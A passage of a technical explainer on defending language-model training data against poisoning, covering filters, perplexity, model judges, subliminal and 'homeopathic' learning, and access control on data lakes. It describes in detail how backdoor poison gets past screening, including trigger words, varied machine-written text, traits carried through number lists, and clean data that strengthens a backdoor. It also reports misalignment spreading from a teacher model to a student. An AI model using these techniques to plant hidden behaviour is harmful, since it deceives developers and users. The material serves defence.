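Deduplication removes copies and near-copies. A common method, MinHash, breaks each document into short overlapping runs of words and estimates what share of the runs two documents have in common. If two pages contain 110 different runs between them and share 99, their similarity is 90%, and the program would probably keep only one. This should stop an attacker who posts the same paragraph on thousands of sites, but it does little against varied text, which language models now make easy to produce. Hu and colleagues had a model write their poison using 20 subject areas, with 500 topics in each, and 50 writing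 styles, giving 500,000 combinations.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, tested public filters on about 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain, a service that feeds faulty text and code to AI crawlers. Three people checked a sample of 322 responses and found errors in 66.5% of the code and 69.6% of the text. The filters used for StarCoder2, a code model, kept 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code and 95.0% of ordinary files from GitHub. Of the checked code files that passed, 65.2% had errors, nearly the same proportion as before filtering.

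For text, the result depended on the filters. The table shows how much of each kind of text passed the filters used to build three public corpora.

| Text | FineWeb filters | C4 filters | DCLM filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Text already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

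The FineWeb filters removed most of the Poison Fountain text, but mainly because of a rule that most words must contain a letter. The text imitates technical documentation, which is full of numbers and symbols, and the same rule removed even more of the genuine documentation. The DCLM filters rejected nearly everything in the comparison. On its own, DCLM's quality classifier accepted 42.6% of the Poison Fountain text and only 11.2% of real English web pages.

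Text filters can depend more on punctuation than on meaning. Zhang and colleagues also generated nonsense in the style of a crawler trap, a website that produces endless pages to waste a crawler's time. FineWeb's filters kept 91.9% of the pages when each paragraph ended with a full stop and 16.4% when it didn't.

Little text from poison feeds and crawler traps seems to have reached training data so far. Common Crawl stored 14 documents from Poison Fountain's own feed in the first half of 2026. A search of more than 443 million FineWeb documents found one page from a crawler trap.

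### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how surprising a language model finds a text. For a text of *N* tokens, it is

PPL = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token *i* after reading the tokens before it. Suppose the model gives four successive tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

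A filter that removes text with high perplexity should catch gibberish, but ordinary text in the same document lowers the average. The backdoor documents that Souly and colleagues used, for example, opened with ordinary text before the random tokens. If one half of a document has a perplexity of 20 and the other half 20,000, the whole has a perplexity of about 630, which a harmless list of product codes might also reach. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025), which covers documents that a model looks up while answering, therefore splits each text in two and flags it if the perplexities of the two parts are very different or if either is unusually high.

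Fluent poison can be as predictable as clean text, and some of it is more predictable. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) examines poison in training data that an attacker offers to developers to improve their models' test scores. The researchers measured perplexity with GPT-2, an older language model, and set the filter to flag fewer than 5% of clean inputs.

| Dataset | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poisoned | Poisoned inputs caught |
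|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 24.7 | 20.7 | 2.8% |
| TweetEval (sentiment of tweets) | 233.1 | 59.0 | 0% |
| FalseReject (harmless requests that models may refuse) | 92.4 | 34.8 | 0% |

Flagging unusually low perplexity would have worked well on FalseReject, where a random poisoned input had lower perplexity than a random clean one about 92% of the time. On MMLU the figure was only 59%, not much better than guessing. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell whether to flag low or high perplexity, and flagging both produces more false alarms.

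The researchers also tried flagging examples that the model still predicted badly after two rounds of fine-tuning. This failed almost completely because by then the model predicted the poisoned answers better than the clean ones.

### Language models as judges

A language model can look for false claims, faulty code or malicious instructions, which simple rules can't recognise. The developer writes a description of what to remove, gives the model one record at a time and discards the records it rejects. The developer should also instruct the model to ignore any commands inside the record, since an attacker may have written them.

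Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the same criteria that their human checkers had used on Poison Fountain's output. The models' agreement with the human verdicts ranged from 0.16 to 0.57 on kappa, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The three checkers agreed with one another at 0.92 on a similar measure. Much of the task was spotting broken logic and misused functions in code, which tests can probably catch more reliably.

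Judges also reject a lot of clean data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had a judge look for suspicious themes in 1,000 records and then remove every record that matched one. The judge removed 7.8% of a clean dataset of instructions and answers, while a simpler filter that looked for unusually frequent words removed 3.6%.

### Finding 250 documents in a billion

Suppose a corpus has one billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a detector much better than the judge just described finds 90% of the poisoned documents with a false positive rate of 0.1%. It would flag 225 poisoned documents and about a million clean ones, so only about one in 4,400 flagged documents would be poisoned.

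In general, if a fraction *π* of the documents are poisoned, and the detector flags a fraction *r* of the poisoned documents and *f* of the clean ones, the share of flagged documents that are poisoned is

*rπ* / (*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*))

In the table, *r* stays at 90% while the false positive rate falls. The last column assumes one reviewer who spends two minutes on each document.

| False positive rate | Clean documents flagged | Poisoned share of flagged documents | Time to review |
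|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 0.02% | 18 years |
| 0.001% | 10,000 | 2.2% | 2 months |
| 0.0001% | 1,000 | 18% | 1 week |
| 0.00002% | 200 | 53% | 2 days |

Human review becomes easy at a false positive rate of about one in a million. A large company could assign more reviewers and accept one in 100,000. But it is hard even to show that a detector is this accurate. If a detector raises no false alarms on *n* clean documents, the developer can be 95% confident only that its true false positive rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million documents known to be clean.

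Using a judge as a second detector on the flagged documents can reduce the number that reviewers have to read. If the judge caught 90% of the poisoned documents and wrongly rejected 5% of the clean ones, reviewers would have about 200 poisoned documents and 50,000 clean ones to read. This estimate assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic if both misclassify the same strange-looking pages.

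The developer could also discard everything the first detector flags without reading it. This would remove a million documents, only 0.1% of the corpus, which seems worthwhile unless the false alarms are concentrated in a rare language or subject. The false positive rate then matters much less, and the main concern is the 25 poisoned documents that the detector missed. Hu and colleagues argue that filters need to find nearly all the poison, because an attack can succeed with a very small amount.

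Human review is much more practical for fine-tuning sets. In a set with 5,040 clean records and 100 poisoned ones, the same detector would flag 90 poisoned records and about five clean ones. Even with the 7.8% false positive rate of Draganov and colleagues' judge, reviewers would have fewer than 500 records to read, which would take about two days. The harder problem is finding a detector that catches 90% of the poisoned records.

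### Poison in crowdsourced records

In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tested real detectors in a study of a company that fine-tunes a model on mathematics problems and answers from the public. Their attacker contributes poisoned records that make the finished model reveal other people's contributions. With 100 poisoned records in the training set, the open model Qwen2.5-14B reproduced 8.4% of the other contributors' questions almost word for word, compared with 2.4% without poison.

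The poisoned records look harmless. Each asks for a question on some topic, such as matrices, and gives a mathematics question as the response. Furukawa and Oprea tried to find them with three anomaly detectors:

- CVDD learns a set of vectors that describe normal text and flags records that fit none of them well.
- DATE trains a model on puzzles made from the text itself and uses its performance to judge whether a record is unusual.
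- SIK converts each text's representation into a simpler, mostly empty list of numbers and looks for outliers there.

After removing duplicates, they ran each detector on the instructions, the responses and the two together. They set each detector to flag 2% of the records, the true share of poison, which a real defender wouldn't know. They also used a language model as a judge. In the table, precision is the share of flagged records that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned records that the method flagged.

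| Method | Text examined | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | Instructions | 0% | 0% |
| CVDD | Responses | 36.9% | 38.8% |
| CVDD | Both | 13.6% | 14.3% |
| DATE | Instructions | 2.0% | 40.0% |
| DATE | Responses | 0% | 0% |
| DATE | Both | 0% | 0% |
| SIK | Instructions | 0% | 0% |
| SIK | Responses | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| SIK | Both | 0% | 0% |
| Language-model judge | Both | 1.7% | 4.1% |

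Half of the ten configurations found nothing. The detectors flag text that is unlike the rest, and a well-written mathematics question is not unusual in a collection of mathematics problems. CVDD probably did best on responses because most genuine responses solve a problem, while the poisoned ones pose one.

DATE's 40% recall reflects only about two poisoned instructions, 2% of the roughly 100 it flagged. If two is 40% of the total, only about five different poisoned instructions remained after duplicates were removed, so the 100 poisoned records must have reused the same few requests many times. Counting repeated instructions might have exposed this attack better than any of the detectors, although an attacker could easily reword them.

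The judge did no better than chance at catching poisoned records. Its precision and recall imply that it rejected about 235 records, four of them poisoned, and removing 235 at random would have caught four or five. It let nearly all the poisoned records through even though its instructions were to check each record for relevance, responsiveness, safety, privacy and attempts to get around safeguards, and to remove any that didn't serve the task of solving problems. That last instruction arguably covers a request to write a problem.

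Changing the training procedure helped more than most of these filters. When Furukawa and Oprea trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, to predict only the responses and not the instructions, it revealed 1.7% of the questions instead of 6.5%, even though the poison was still in the training data.

### Where screening worked

Screening works much better on crude poison. Draganov and colleagues tested a word-frequency filter and a judge on several known attacks. In the first, the attacker inserted an odd trigger word, "BadMagick", and the team gave the filters no advance information about it. For the other attacks, the team gave the defender detailed information.

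| Poisoned data | Caught by word frequency | Caught by judge |
|---|---|---|
| Records with an inserted trigger word | 100% | 100% |
| Facts that lead a model to adopt Hitler's persona | 100% | 100% |
| A dataset about Israeli dishes with a hidden effect | 0% | 100% |
| Harmless-looking answers that carry a code (two versions) | Not tested | 100% |

Even on the first attack, where the judge succeeded, it also rejected 6% of the records without the trigger. Its false positive rate was below 0.1% on the attacks it had been told about. This suggests that judges are most useful after an incident, when the developer knows what to look for. If Larkspur could describe some of the posts the intruder had added, a judge might find the rest.

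*Winter Soldier* (2025) reports that an off-the-shelf quality classifier marked all of the study's poisoned pretraining texts as low quality. The researchers had not tried to disguise the texts, and they expect that later attacks could be harder to spot.

Medical misinformation is harder to screen out because a false claim about a drug can be as well written as a true one. A 2025 study in *Nature Medicine* examined this kind of poisoning. The survey *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that poisoning as little as 0.001% of the training tokens can degrade a medical model's answers. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, that is a million tokens, or about 600 documents as long as those in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Filters for format and fluency don't check whether claims are true, so a developer would have to compare the claims in these documents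 with a trusted medical source.

### Traits passed on through harmless data

A judge that understands every record perfectly could still miss poison if the harm isn't in the meaning of the records. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a teacher model passes a trait to a student model through data unrelated to the trait. In an example from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the experimenter tells the teacher that it is obsessed with cats and asks it to continue lists of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982. A student trained on these lists may then name the cat as its favourite animal, although the lists contain no words.

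In the original experiments, the student picked up the teacher's trait only when both models started from the same base model. The effect almost disappeared when Qwen was trained on data from GPT-4o. One explanation is that the teacher's instructions slightly change how often it produces certain numbers, and training a student with the same starting weights on those numbers links them to the same trait. If so, recording which model generated the data is more useful than checking the data again.

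The condition does not always hold, however. Draganov and colleagues transferred attitudes between different model families using ordinary questions and answers instead of numbers, and these subtler traits still passed to the student despite every data-level defence they tested, including spectral methods. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that traits fall into clusters, so data from a teacher with one trait can push a student towards similar ones.

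It is less clear how much subliminal learning depends on the fine-tuning method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights. *Homeopathic Learning* reports that one model also picked up a trait when the researchers trained all its weights, but in most of those runs the trait disappeared later in training.

Misalignment can spread in the same way as harmless preferences such as a liking for cats. In another experiment in *Homeopathic Learning*, training a student on lists of numbers from a misaligned teacher made the student misaligned.

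### Clean data that strengthens poison

Developers often test a new dataset by training a small model on it and checking how the model behaves. *Homeopathic Learning* shows that a dataset can pass this test and still change a model's behavior when combined with other data. The researchers told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then trained another copy on these lists, and it never answered in German. But when they added 100,000 similar lists that an ordinary copy had made for users with other names or no name, the trained model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never for anyone else.

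The extra training doesn't explain this, because training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German. The researchers' explanation is that the name and the number task always appear together in the poisoned data, so the model can link German to the task, which doesn't come up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the only explanation for the German.

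They describe this with a simple statistical model. If there are *n*ₚ poisoned and *n*꜀ clean examples, the fraction of the trait that appears when a prompt contains the trigger is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*꜀))

*q* measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger. The researchers use *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, *L* = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples reduces the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises *L* to 76%. Adding 100,000 unrelated clean examples leaves *L* at 3%, because *q* is 0.

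The experiments followed the same pattern. Replacing the clean number lists with general instructions and answers reduced the German responses to zero. The effect also appeared in tasks that did not involve a teacher model:

| Poisoned examples | Behaviour measured | Without clean data | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated bird names, given to Michael | Answers like a person from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
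| Answers that cheat on a task, with a prompt that permits it | Misaligned answers when that prompt is present | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Digits 0 to 4 with a white patch, labelled as 7 | Other digits with the patch classified as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The models were small, and nobody has yet shown the effect in pretraining. Even so, the results are a good reason to test a delivery together with the data the developer plans to mix it with. If the developer had trained a test model only on Larkspur's posts, a backdoor might have stayed hidden until the posts were mixed with similar ones from other forums.

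The trigger also has to distinguish the poisoned examples from the clean ones. When the researchers removed the names from all the prompts, the German responses disappeared in all nine settings they tried. They suggest that developers could remove or standardise features that identify a source, such as a supplier's own template, before mixing data, but they haven't tested this as a defence. The supplier's identity should still go into the provenance record, where the model won't see it.

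A judge can also consider the effect of many similar records. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) first rates a whole dataset for features associated with misalignment, then asks a judge whether each row would contribute to misalignment if a developer trained a model on many rows like it. This is a better question than whether the row is harmful to read, but it doesn't cover the effect of mixing the rows with clean data.

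### Raising the attacker's costs

Screening can still make an attack much harder. If a filter catches a fraction *r* of the poison, an attacker who needs *n* documents in the corpus must submit *n*/(1 − *r*). With a 90% catch rate, an attacker who needs 250 documents must submit 2,500. An outsider who posts website comments would have to target about 1.9 million pages instead of 192,000, or 19 million with a 99% catch rate, and posting on that scale is more likely to attract attention. A malicious supplier can add the extra documents with little effort, but they then make up a larger share of the delivery, which makes them easier for outlier detectors to find.

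This calculation assumes that the filter catches the same share of whatever the attacker writes. It will catch a smaller share if the attacker can test documents against it first and submit only those that pass. Anyone can do this with the public filters behind FineWeb or Dolma 3. Zhang and colleagues ran three published poisoning attacks through public pipelines, and the survival rates for poisoned and clean versions differed by at most 6.4 percentage points.

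Poison that avoids a filter is not always weaker. A developer could easily remove web pages that contain chat transcripts in a model's format, but this would miss poison written as ordinary prose, which worked best for Hu and colleagues. They consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run, for example by requiring a person to approve risky ones.

A developer should therefore add private checks to the public filters and change them from time to time. The rules, thresholds and judge instructions need the same protection as the data.

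## Role-based access control on a data lake

Screening does little good if someone can add records to the corpus after the filters have run. Access control limits which people and programs can read, write or delete each file. Role-based access control (RBAC) grants these permissions to roles, such as "labeller", and gives people and programs the roles they need for their work. When a labeller changes jobs, an administrator can remove that role instead of revoking each permission separately.

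### How the system decides on a request

A widely used formal description of RBAC comes from Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*. It uses four sets:

- *U* is the set of users. Sandhu and colleagues treat a user as a person for simplicity, but many users of a data lake are programs.
- *R* is the set of roles, each of which corresponds to a job.
- *P* is the set of permissions. Each one allows an operation on some object, such as deleting files from a particular folder.
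- *S* is the set of sessions. In a session, one user works with some or all of their roles switched on.

Two relations connect these sets. User assignment, UA, is a list of pairs (*u*, *r*) that records which users have which roles. Permission assignment, PA, is a list of pairs (*p*, *r*) that records which permissions each role has. In a session *s*, the user can activate only roles that UA gives them:

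roles(*s*) ⊆ {*r* : (user(*s*), *r*) ∈ UA}

When session *s* requests permission *p*, the system allows the request if at least one active role has that permission:

allow(*s*, *p*) if there is an *r* in roles(*s*) with (*p*, *r*) ∈ PA

Permissions in this model can only grant access, and the system refuses any request that no permission allows. An administrator who forgets a rule therefore locks somebody out instead of letting them in.

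Suppose Priya has two roles, curator and labeller, and only curators may delete files from the quarantine folder. She has activated only the labeller role when a faulty script she is running tries to delete a quarantined file. The permission assignment (PA) contains the pair (delete quarantined files, curator), but curator is not among her active roles, so the system refuses. If she activated the curator role, the same request would succeed.

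Roles can also inherit from one another. If "senior curator" inherits from "curator", the system checks the permissions of the active role and of every role below it.

### Separation of duties

Some combinations of roles are dangerous for one person to hold. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) defines static separation of duty as a pair (*rs*, *n*), where *rs* is a set of roles and no user may have *n* or more of them. For example, the rule ({curator, approver}, 2) means that nobody can be both a curator and an approver, so fraud requires two people to collude. The NIST model became an American national standard in 2004.

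Ferraiolo and colleagues also define a dynamic version, which lets a user have both roles but not activate them at the same time. This is too weak for training data, because someone with both roles could write a poisoned batch as a curator, then switch to the approver role and approve it.

The static rule has loopholes too. If a "data lead" role inherits from both curator and approver, anyone assigned to it gets the permissions of both without being assigned either one directly. The NIST model closes this loophole by counting inherited roles. An administrator could also give the approver role permission to write data, which would defeat the separation without changing anyone's roles. Sandhu and colleagues therefore suggest also allowing only one role in an exclusive set to have a given permission.

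### Why a data lake is harder to guard than a database

A conventional database is one program that stores the data and answers every request, so it can check every request. In a data lake, separate systems do these jobs:

- Object storage holds the data files. Any program with a suitable storage credential can open them.
- Table metadata lists the files that make up each version of a table. In Apache Iceberg, a common table format, these lists are themselves files in storage.
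- The catalogue links each table's name to its current metadata, and often holds the permissions.
- Query engines, such as Apache Spark and Amazon Athena, read and write tables for users. One lake may have several.

Suppose the catalogue lets Priya read a table of forum posts but not change it. If a forgotten storage policy lets her account write to the folder that holds the table's files, she can replace one of them directly. The catalogue's entry stays the same, and the next program that reads the table gets the altered posts.

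An account can therefore write to a folder if either the catalogue or the storage system allows it. If the catalogue lists four accounts and the storage system lists 30, with two on both lists, 32 accounts can write. Someone who reviewed only the catalogue would miss 28 of them.

AWS's *Underlying data access control* warns that Lake Formation, Amazon's permission system for data lakes, does not block direct access to files if IAM, Amazon's general permission system, permits it. Administrators have to block that access separately. Databricks' *Connect to cloud object storage using Unity Catalog* gives the same warning about its own catalogue and adds that direct access does not appear in the catalogue's audit or lineage records. An investigator looking for a compromised supplier's data could then miss any copies made this way.

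### Short-lived credentials

The usual remedy is to take permanent storage credentials away from users and let the catalogue issue temporary ones. Vendors call this credential vending. AWS's *Storage access management* describes how it works in Lake Formation:

1. A user or job asks a query engine for a table.
2. The engine checks with Lake Formation whether the user may read that table and the requested columns. If not, the request fails.
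3. Lake Formation uses its own storage role to create a temporary credential that works only for the table's location, and gives it to the engine.
4. The engine uses the credential to fetch the files.
5. The files contain the whole table, so the engine removes any rows and columns the user may not see and returns the rest.

Athena discards the temporary credential when the query ends, according to AWS's *How Athena accesses data registered with Lake Formation*. AWS's reference for *get-temporary-glue-table-credentials*, a command that issues such credentials, gives a lifetime of 15 minutes to six hours but also lists a maximum of 12 hours.

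A credential's short lifetime limits how much a thief can copy, but it hardly limits poisoning. The 250 documents that planted the gibberish backdoor would fill about 1.7 megabytes, which an attacker could upload in seconds. The folders the credential covers and whether it allows writing matter much more for poisoning.

The arrangement also makes the catalogue a single point of failure. In May 2026, Apache disclosed four flaws in its Polaris catalogue that could cause it to issue credentials for more than the table a user was allowed to access, and fixed them in version 1.4.1. A catalogue can't grant more access than its own storage role has, so a developer can limit the damage from such flaws by giving each part of the lake a separate storage role.

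### Differences between current systems

All the main systems can tie file access to a role, but they check it in different places and start with different settings:

- AWS Lake Formation has little effect until somebody configures it. As AWS's *Changing the default settings for your data lake* explains, the initial settings give full rights over the catalogue's tables to every account that IAM allows to use the catalogue. Administrators also have to register each storage location before Lake Formation controls access to the files there.
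- Databricks Unity Catalog has a safer default for outside query engines. They cannot get credentials until an administrator turns external access on, and only a catalogue's owner can grant the necessary privilege, according to Databricks. However, an older way of connecting storage, the DBFS mount, bypasses Unity Catalog entirely, as Databricks warns.
- Apache Polaris is an open-source catalogue for Iceberg tables. Apache Polaris enforces its privileges correctly only if each table's files have a directory to themselves and the directories are arranged like the catalogue. If two tables share a directory, a credential for one can open the other's files.
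- Apache Ranger lets administrators write rules centrally, and plug-ins inside the query engines and other services enforce them. A program that opens the files without going through a protected service escapes the check, so the storage system needs rules of its own.

Machine-learning jobs often need files instead of query results. On June 11, AWS (2026) announced that Lake Formation's table permissions can now cover direct access to files. The credential for this access opens every row and column, so only users with access to the full table can get one, according to AWS's *Accessing Amazon S3 locations*. Unity Catalog similarly does not issue credentials for tables with row filters or column masks, according to Databricks' *Unity Catalog credential vending for external system access*.

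Permissions to write files are less precise. In Lake Formation, the SELECT permission gives read access to a table's files, but the only listed permission for writing them directly is SUPER, which also lets the user alter or drop the table. In Apache Polaris' *Role-Based Access Control*, the privilege to write a table's data comes with a credential that can also read it. For existing tables, Unity Catalog likewise offers either read access or both read and write access. None of these suits a crawler, which needs to add new files but not to read or replace old ones.

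The query engine can also limit what a team can do. In an older release of Starburst, a commercial engine, turning on Lake Formation's temporary credentials makes the catalogue read-only, according to Starburst's *AWS Lake Formation access control support*. A team that needs to write from such an engine may be tempted to give it a permanent storage credential, which would bring back the original problem.

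### Four storage zones

A developer can use roles to control how data moves through the lake. In the following design, the lake has four zones (quarantine, cleaned, approved and frozen), each with its own bucket, which is a top-level storage container. Separate buckets are safer than folders because, in Lake Formation's direct file access, a folder without its own table inherits permissions from the nearest registered location above it. A new quarantine folder could therefore give write access to people who were meant to have it only elsewhere.

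A record from the web passes through the zones like this:

1. The crawler saves each page as a new file in quarantine. Deliveries from suppliers such as Larkspur go there too.
2. A curator runs the cleaning and screening programs on the quarantined files and writes the surviving records to the cleaned zone. Labellers add their labels there in separate files.
3. The curator groups records and labels into a batch and signs its Merkle root.
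4. An approver checks the screening results, reads a sample and signs the same root, or rejects the batch.
5. A copying service confirms that two different people have signed the root and copies the batch to the approved zone.
6. For each training run, a curator combines approved batches into a candidate training set in the cleaned zone and signs its root. An approver repeats the combination on another machine, compares the roots and signs too. The copying service then writes the set to the frozen zone, where nobody can change it.
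7. The training job recomputes the root of the frozen set, checks both signatures and starts training.

The copying service is necessary because RBAC can restrict who approves a batch but cannot check that cleaning and approval happened in the right order. Sandhu and colleagues explicitly leave sequences of operations to other controls.

| Role | Read | Write | Delete | Approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
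| Crawler | Nothing | New files in quarantine | Nothing | Nothing |
| Labeller | Cleaned | New label files in cleaned | Nothing | Nothing |
| Curator | Quarantine, cleaned, approved | Cleaned | Quarantine, cleaned | Nothing |
| Approver | Cleaned, approved | Nothing | Nothing | Batches and training sets |
| Copying service | Cleaned, approved | New files in approved and frozen | Nothing | Nothing |
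| Training job | Frozen | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Auditor | All zones | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The approver role cannot be combined with the crawler, labeller or curator role. The training job saves its checkpoints outside the lake, so it needs no write access to any zone.

The crawler's permission has to come from the storage system, because the catalogues' write credentials also allow reading. On Amazon S3, permission to upload a file normally also allows replacing an existing file of the same name, so the administrator should add a policy that rejects uploads under a name already in use. The crawler then has direct access to one bucket and no access to the others.

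### How many accounts an attacker needs

Suppose an attacker wants to add a record that an honest curator or approver would reject. The crawler's account can put the record in quarantine, where the curator's checks will stop it. A labeller's account can attach a false label, but the batch still has to pass the curator and the approver. A curator's account can write the record to the cleaned zone and sign the batch, but cannot approve it. An approver's account can approve a batch but cannot add the record to one. The copying service can write directly to the frozen zone, but the training job will reject any set that is not signed by both the curator and the approver. The auditor's account can't change anything.

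The training job's account cannot write to the lake either. But permissions on the lake do not stop someone who controls the job's code from removing the signature check or building poison into the program. A second person should therefore approve changes to that code, and the job should have no internet access.

Separating the two roles therefore means that an attacker needs both a curator's and an approver's account, instead of just one. An example in the Apache Polaris documentation lacks this separation. Bob, a data engineer, can create tables in the "bronze" zone and has full administrative rights over the "silver" and "gold" zones. Mark, a data scientist, trains models on the gold zone and can only read it. An attacker who stole Bob's account could write a record directly into Mark's training data, while one who stole Mark's could not alter any data.

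The benefit also depends on how many people have each role. If an attacker takes over each account with probability *q* in a year, independently of the others, the chance of getting at least one of *c* curators and at least one of *a* approvers is

(1 − (1 − *q*)^*c*) × (1 − (1 − *q*)^*a*)

The table assumes that *q* is 2% and that eight people prepare and approve the data.

| Arrangement | Accounts needed | Chance in a year |
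|---|---|---|
| All eight can write to every zone | 1 | 15% |
| All eight can prepare or approve, but never the same batch | 2 | 1.0% |
| Five curators and three approvers | 2 | 0.6% |
| Five curators, three approvers, and two administrators who can each change permissions alone | 1 | 4.5% |
| The same, but both administrators must agree to any change | 2 | 0.6% |

Separating the roles cuts the risk by a factor of about 26, but having two administrators who can each act alone undoes much of the benefit. An attacker who steals an administrator's account can give it both roles or switch off the rule that keeps them apart. Sandhu and colleagues recommend separate administrative roles that let their members change permissions but not use them. This helps against mistakes, but an administrator who controls a second account can grant the permissions to that account. Requiring two administrators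 to agree is much safer.

People can become administrators without anyone intending it. In Unity Catalog, whoever creates a table becomes its first owner, and owners can grant others access to it. Databricks' *Unity Catalog best practices* recommends transferring ownership to a suitable group. That group should be small, since every member belongs in the administrators' row of the table.

The percentages are illustrative, and the assumption of independence is optimistic because one phishing campaign might compromise both a curator and an approver. Separation also fails completely if one person has an account in each role, because the system treats the accounts as two users. Sandhu and colleagues note that the constraints work only if each person has exactly one identity.

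A small team may not have enough people for fixed roles. It can use the table's second arrangement, in which everyone can both prepare and approve batches, and which protects nearly as well against stolen accounts. The copying service must then refuse any batch that the same person prepared and approved, because a list of roles cannot express that rule.

### Attribute-based control

More roles are needed when people should have access to only part of a zone. Suppose the developer has 30 suppliers and works in eight languages, and each curator should handle only certain combinations of supplier and language. RBAC would need a role for each combination, such as "curator of Larkspur's German data", which makes 240 curator roles and another 240 for labellers. Sandhu and colleagues mention systems with hundreds or thousands of roles and call managing them a formidable task.

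Attribute-based access control (ABAC) compares properties of the user, the data and sometimes the circumstances, such as the time of day. If each file has tags for its supplier and language, one rule can replace all 240 curator roles:

allow user *u* to write file *f* if *u* is an active curator, supplier(*f*) is on *u*'s list of suppliers, and language(*f*) is on *u*'s list of languages

When a new supplier arrives, an administrator adds its name to a few curators' lists. With RBAC, the same change would require eight new curator roles and eight new labeller roles. If there were only one supplier and two languages, two roles would be simpler and easier to check than the lists.

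The tags then need protection. If a rule lets training jobs read any file tagged "approved", anyone who can edit tags can approve data, even if their role doesn't give them that right. Finding out who can write to a folder also becomes harder, because the answer depends on every user's attributes and every file's tags. It therefore seems best to separate curators from approvers with fixed roles, and use attributes only to narrow what each role can access.

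Support for attribute-based access control (ABAC) is also better for reading than for writing. Databricks describes its credential vending as coarse-grained and has developed attribute-based rules for the rows and columns that outside engines read.

### Reviewing who can write

Much of the access control on data lakes is designed to keep data confidential. Row filters and column masks limit what people can see, but they don't stop an account that can replace the whole file. When AWS demonstrated the new file permissions with a fictional financial company, it hid two columns of a table from an analyst but gave the processing job every permission on that table. This is reasonable if the main concern is leaked account numbers, but an attacker trying to poison the data would target the job's account.

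Databricks advises customers to reserve direct permission to modify production tables for service principals, which are accounts that belong to programs, and says users rarely need to write files directly to a storage location. It recommends running jobs under these accounts to avoid accidental overwriting, but this also helps against poisoning because fewer personal accounts would let an attacker change the data. However, anyone who can edit a job's code can use its write permission. If ten engineers can change the cleaning script without review, all ten can in effect modify the tables it writes to.

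A review of write access should therefore go zone by zone. The reviewer first lists every account that can write to the zone, through the catalogue or directly through storage, then lists anyone who can change those permissions, edit tags that grant access, or alter the code of a job that writes there. For the frozen zone described above, the first list should contain only the copying service. Any other account there is either a mistake or an emergency account that should have an owner and an expiry date.

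This list may be hard to compile. Sandhu and colleagues observe that on Unix it is easy to see who belongs to a group, but finding out what the group can do generally means searching the entire file system. The NIST proposal requires products to list the users in a role but makes listing the role's permissions optional, because many established products could not do it. A product can therefore conform to the core of the proposal without letting an administrator look up what curators are allowed to write.

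Temporary credentials also complicate the review because a job can succeed without a Lake Formation permission. AWS's plug-in for direct file access checks Lake Formation first, but if Lake Formation does not manage the location, the plug-in tries another permission system and can then fall back on IAM. Developers should turn off this fallback for the approved and frozen zones so that a missing registration causes an error instead of going unnoticed.

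### Poison that breaks no rule

These access controls do not stop a crawler from saving a poisoned web page. The crawler's role permits it to save pages, so the system correctly allows the write, and the attacker does not need to take over an account. If the page looks harmless, it will pass an honest curator's filters, an honest approver will sign the batch, and the training job will find the signatures valid.

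The zones can still help by giving the developer time. Larkspur's tampered posts went into a new dataset three days after delivery. If the developer had kept every delivery in quarantine for 30 days, Larkspur would have had almost four more weeks to discover the intruder and warn its customers before anyone used the posts. A long quarantine is fine for an archive of old forum posts but awkward for news, and it won't help with poison that nobody reports.

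## Stolen credentials, insiders and recovery

Roles limit what an account can do, but a storage system cannot detect whether someone else is using the account or whether its owner has turned against the company. Both problems have occurred at companies that hold training data or train models. In most of the documented cases, the person could change files as well as read them. There is no public evidence that anyone altered training data, but the companies have said little about whether they checked.

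### Breaches at data suppliers

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for customers that include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In March 2026, an attacker got into its systems through third-party software. TechInformed traces the attack from Trivy, a security scanner compromised on 19 March, to LiteLLM, a library that connects applications to AI services, on 24 March. The Record reports that the attackers may have taken over an account with the right to publish LiteLLM. Their versions of the library collected credentials from the systems that installed them.

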